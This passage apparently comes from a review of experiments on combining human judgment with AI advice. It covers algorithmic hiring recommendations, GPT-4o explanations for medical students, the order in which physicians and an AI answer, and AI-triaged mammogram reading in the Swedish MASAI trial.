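### Advice for the cases people find hard

An algorithm can also leave the easy cases to people and tailor its advice to the ones they find hard. Suppose six job applicants have the same personality type. Four are good engineers, and two are bad candidates for sales jobs. An algorithm that uses only personality type and decides alone should hire all six, because four are good. But if a manager makes the decisions and already knows that all the engineers are good, she will hire them whatever the algorithm recommends. Its advice then affects only the two sales applicants,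 so it should recommend against hiring anyone with this personality type. She follows that advice only for the sales applicants, so all six decisions are correct.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this approach on 1,083 people recruited online. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions and knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. All applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Using either the role or the personality type alone in the best possible way would have made 76% of decisions correct.

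Without recommendations, participants were right 69.5% of the time. An algorithm that recommended the decisions it would have made on its own raised this to 76.2%, no better than it could have achieved without the participants. An algorithm that ignored the engineers and gave the best advice for the other applicants raised it to 81.6%, an example of complementarity, in which people and an algorithm do better together than either would alone.

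The successful algorithm still gave a recommendation for every applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two versions that gave none for some personality types. Participants were right 78.8% of the time with the version based on the algorithm's own best decisions, and 80.1% with the version aimed at the uncertain roles. In theory, the second version should have been the best of all, with only one mistake in 25 decisions. But people often chose badly when they had no recommendation, or perhaps found the rule too complicated. Their earlier model of costly overrides had suggested withholding advice in uncertain cases, but this experiment gives that idea only limited support.

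Advice of this kind is risky if the professional stops thinking. In the example of the six applicants, a manager who follows every recommendation rejects four good engineers and is right about only two applicants, compared with four under the ordinary algorithm. The design therefore relies on people to reject wrong advice in the easy cases.

Participants could do this with almost no effort. The screen showed the applicant's role, participants had already seen how the algorithm worked, and the study had screened out the roughly 35% of people who began the survey but misunderstood the rules. A real manager might have to read a file or make a phone call to learn that a case is easy. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that an assumption in their framework fails if a recommendation also changes how much effort people put in.

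### Explanations that persuade in both directions

An explanation should help a professional check the AI's advice, because she can compare the reasons given with what she knows. But a language model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 257 medical students in Wuhan. The students answered 15 prescribing questions by dividing 100 percentage points among five drugs, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. The AI was right on about 73% of the questions. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning.

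When the AI was right, the explanation raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 points. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered that probability by 4.9 points. The average effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = about 3.3 points

so explanations helped overall. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do net harm only if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time.

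Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw the AI's uncertainty, expressed as probabilities for its top two choices, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations did more harm with the probabilities (6.6 points) than with a single recommendation (3.1 points). Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, even when the AI was wrong.

The effect also depended on the student. Among less able, overconfident students, explanations added 9.9 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 2.5 when it was wrong. Among able students who were appropriately unsure, they added 3.6 points when the AI was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong. At the AI's actual accuracy, this works out to a clear gain for the first group and a loss of about 0.7 points for the second. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation before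 a hospital uses it to decide which doctors should see explanations.

Khanna and colleagues argue for showing explanations selectively and estimate that this would be worth billions of dollars worldwide, extrapolating from exam questions to 500 million diagnoses a year. The benefit in their experiment would be more modest. Showing explanations only when the AI was right would raise the average gain from 3.3 to 4.6 points, even if the system identified those cases perfectly. Students would also soon learn that a missing explanation meant the AI was probably wrong, which could change how they used its advice.

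The experiment does not show whether explanations reduce effort, because students had to answer first, as in the earlier Wuhan study, and each question contained all the available facts about the patient. A doctor who gets a persuasive paragraph before examining a patient might order fewer tests, or she might learn from it which test to order.

### Who answers first

Requiring professionals to record their own answer before they see the AI's advice is a common way to prevent overreliance. It ensures that they do some work first, but it takes time, and they may still work carelessly.

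Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared giving AI advice before and after physicians made their own diagnoses. Seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as reference websites, and then entered their answers into the system. In both groups, the AI then compared its diagnoses with the physician's, criticised both and invited discussion.

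Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82% when they answered first. The difference could be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians achieved with conventional resources, and neither clearly differed from the AI alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (p = 0.026).

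Seeing the AI first also saved about a minute per case, from an average of 11.5 minutes, though this too could be due to chance. Physicians in that group did not have to write a separate first answer, so a shorter time would not show that they thought less. These results do not support the idea that doctors must answer first to use AI well. But the AI was very good at these cases, so relying on it rarely did harm, and a weaker AI could reverse the result.

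The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answer. It had been instructed to analyse the case independently, but the physician's answer apparently influenced it. A second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to catch an error, and a physician may mistake it for confirmation.

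A parallel design would avoid both kinds of influence. The physician and the AI would each answer without seeing the other's answer, and the system would then compare the two. The trial did not include this design, which would require the same extra work as any other that has physicians answer first.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an approach between full automation and equal attention to every case. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one guided by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas in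 higher-risk images.

The trial's 2025 report in *The Lancet Digital Health* covers workload and detection. Its 2026 report in *The Lancet* adds results on *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

| | Two readers without AI | AI-guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
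| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI-guided reading cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers, while false alarms stayed nearly the same, at about 1.5% of women. Higher detection alone does not prove that screening improved, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of what radiologists missed. The small fall in their number could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that their rate did not rise by an unacceptable amount.

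The result is also relevant to moral hazard, because a radiologist who reads alone and sees a low score has a reason to hurry. If many had hurried and missed visible cancers, interval cancers should have increased. Radiologists may still have spent less time on low-risk images, but any harm from this did not outweigh the benefits of the AI.

The trial cannot show what raised detection, because radiologists received a risk score and marks on the image at the same time as the number of readers changed. The number of readings also does not show how long each one took. A further trial could hide the score from radiologists while still using it to decide how many should read each mammogram.

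### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions about whether to show people an uncertain AI's advice. Much of the disagreement depends on what information the AI has that the person lacks. When the AI gave a statement about a 50% chance of being true, that estimate gave fact-checkers almost no information, and hiding it made little difference. In the hiring experiment, the algorithm had the applicant's personality type even when its recommendation was uncertain, so withholding its advice deprived people of useful information.

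Studies also disagree about how much detail to show with the advice. A simple cut-off helped loan specialists, who gave too little weight to an AI that had all the useful information they had. Explanations made medical students give the AI's advice more weight, which improved their decisions when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Before choosing a display, an organisation therefore has to know whether its staff tend to override good advice or accept bad advice, because a design that encourages people to follow the AI will help in the first case and do harm in the second.

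All these designs work only if the AI's errors are at least partly predictable. The fact-checking system had tens of thousands of statements with known answers for calibration, and the bad predictions in the respiratory study had been identified in advance. A hospital that waits years for outcomes has fewer known answers, and its estimates of the AI's errors may be out of date by the time it uses them.

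Most of these experiments have the same limitation as the earlier clinical ones, which is that all the relevant information was on the screen. Only the fact-checking study measured whether people searched for more information, and its participants were amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement. MASAI took place in routine care but did not measure attention.

An organisation that already displays an AI's probabilities can start by grouping its past cases by displayed probability and, where the truth is known, comparing how often its staff and the AI were right. If staff do worse than the AI at high and low probabilities, the organisation can check their time records to see whether they are hurrying through those cases or working hard and overriding good advice. Automation could help in either situation, but the organisation has a reason to pay for more careful checking only if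 staff are hurrying.
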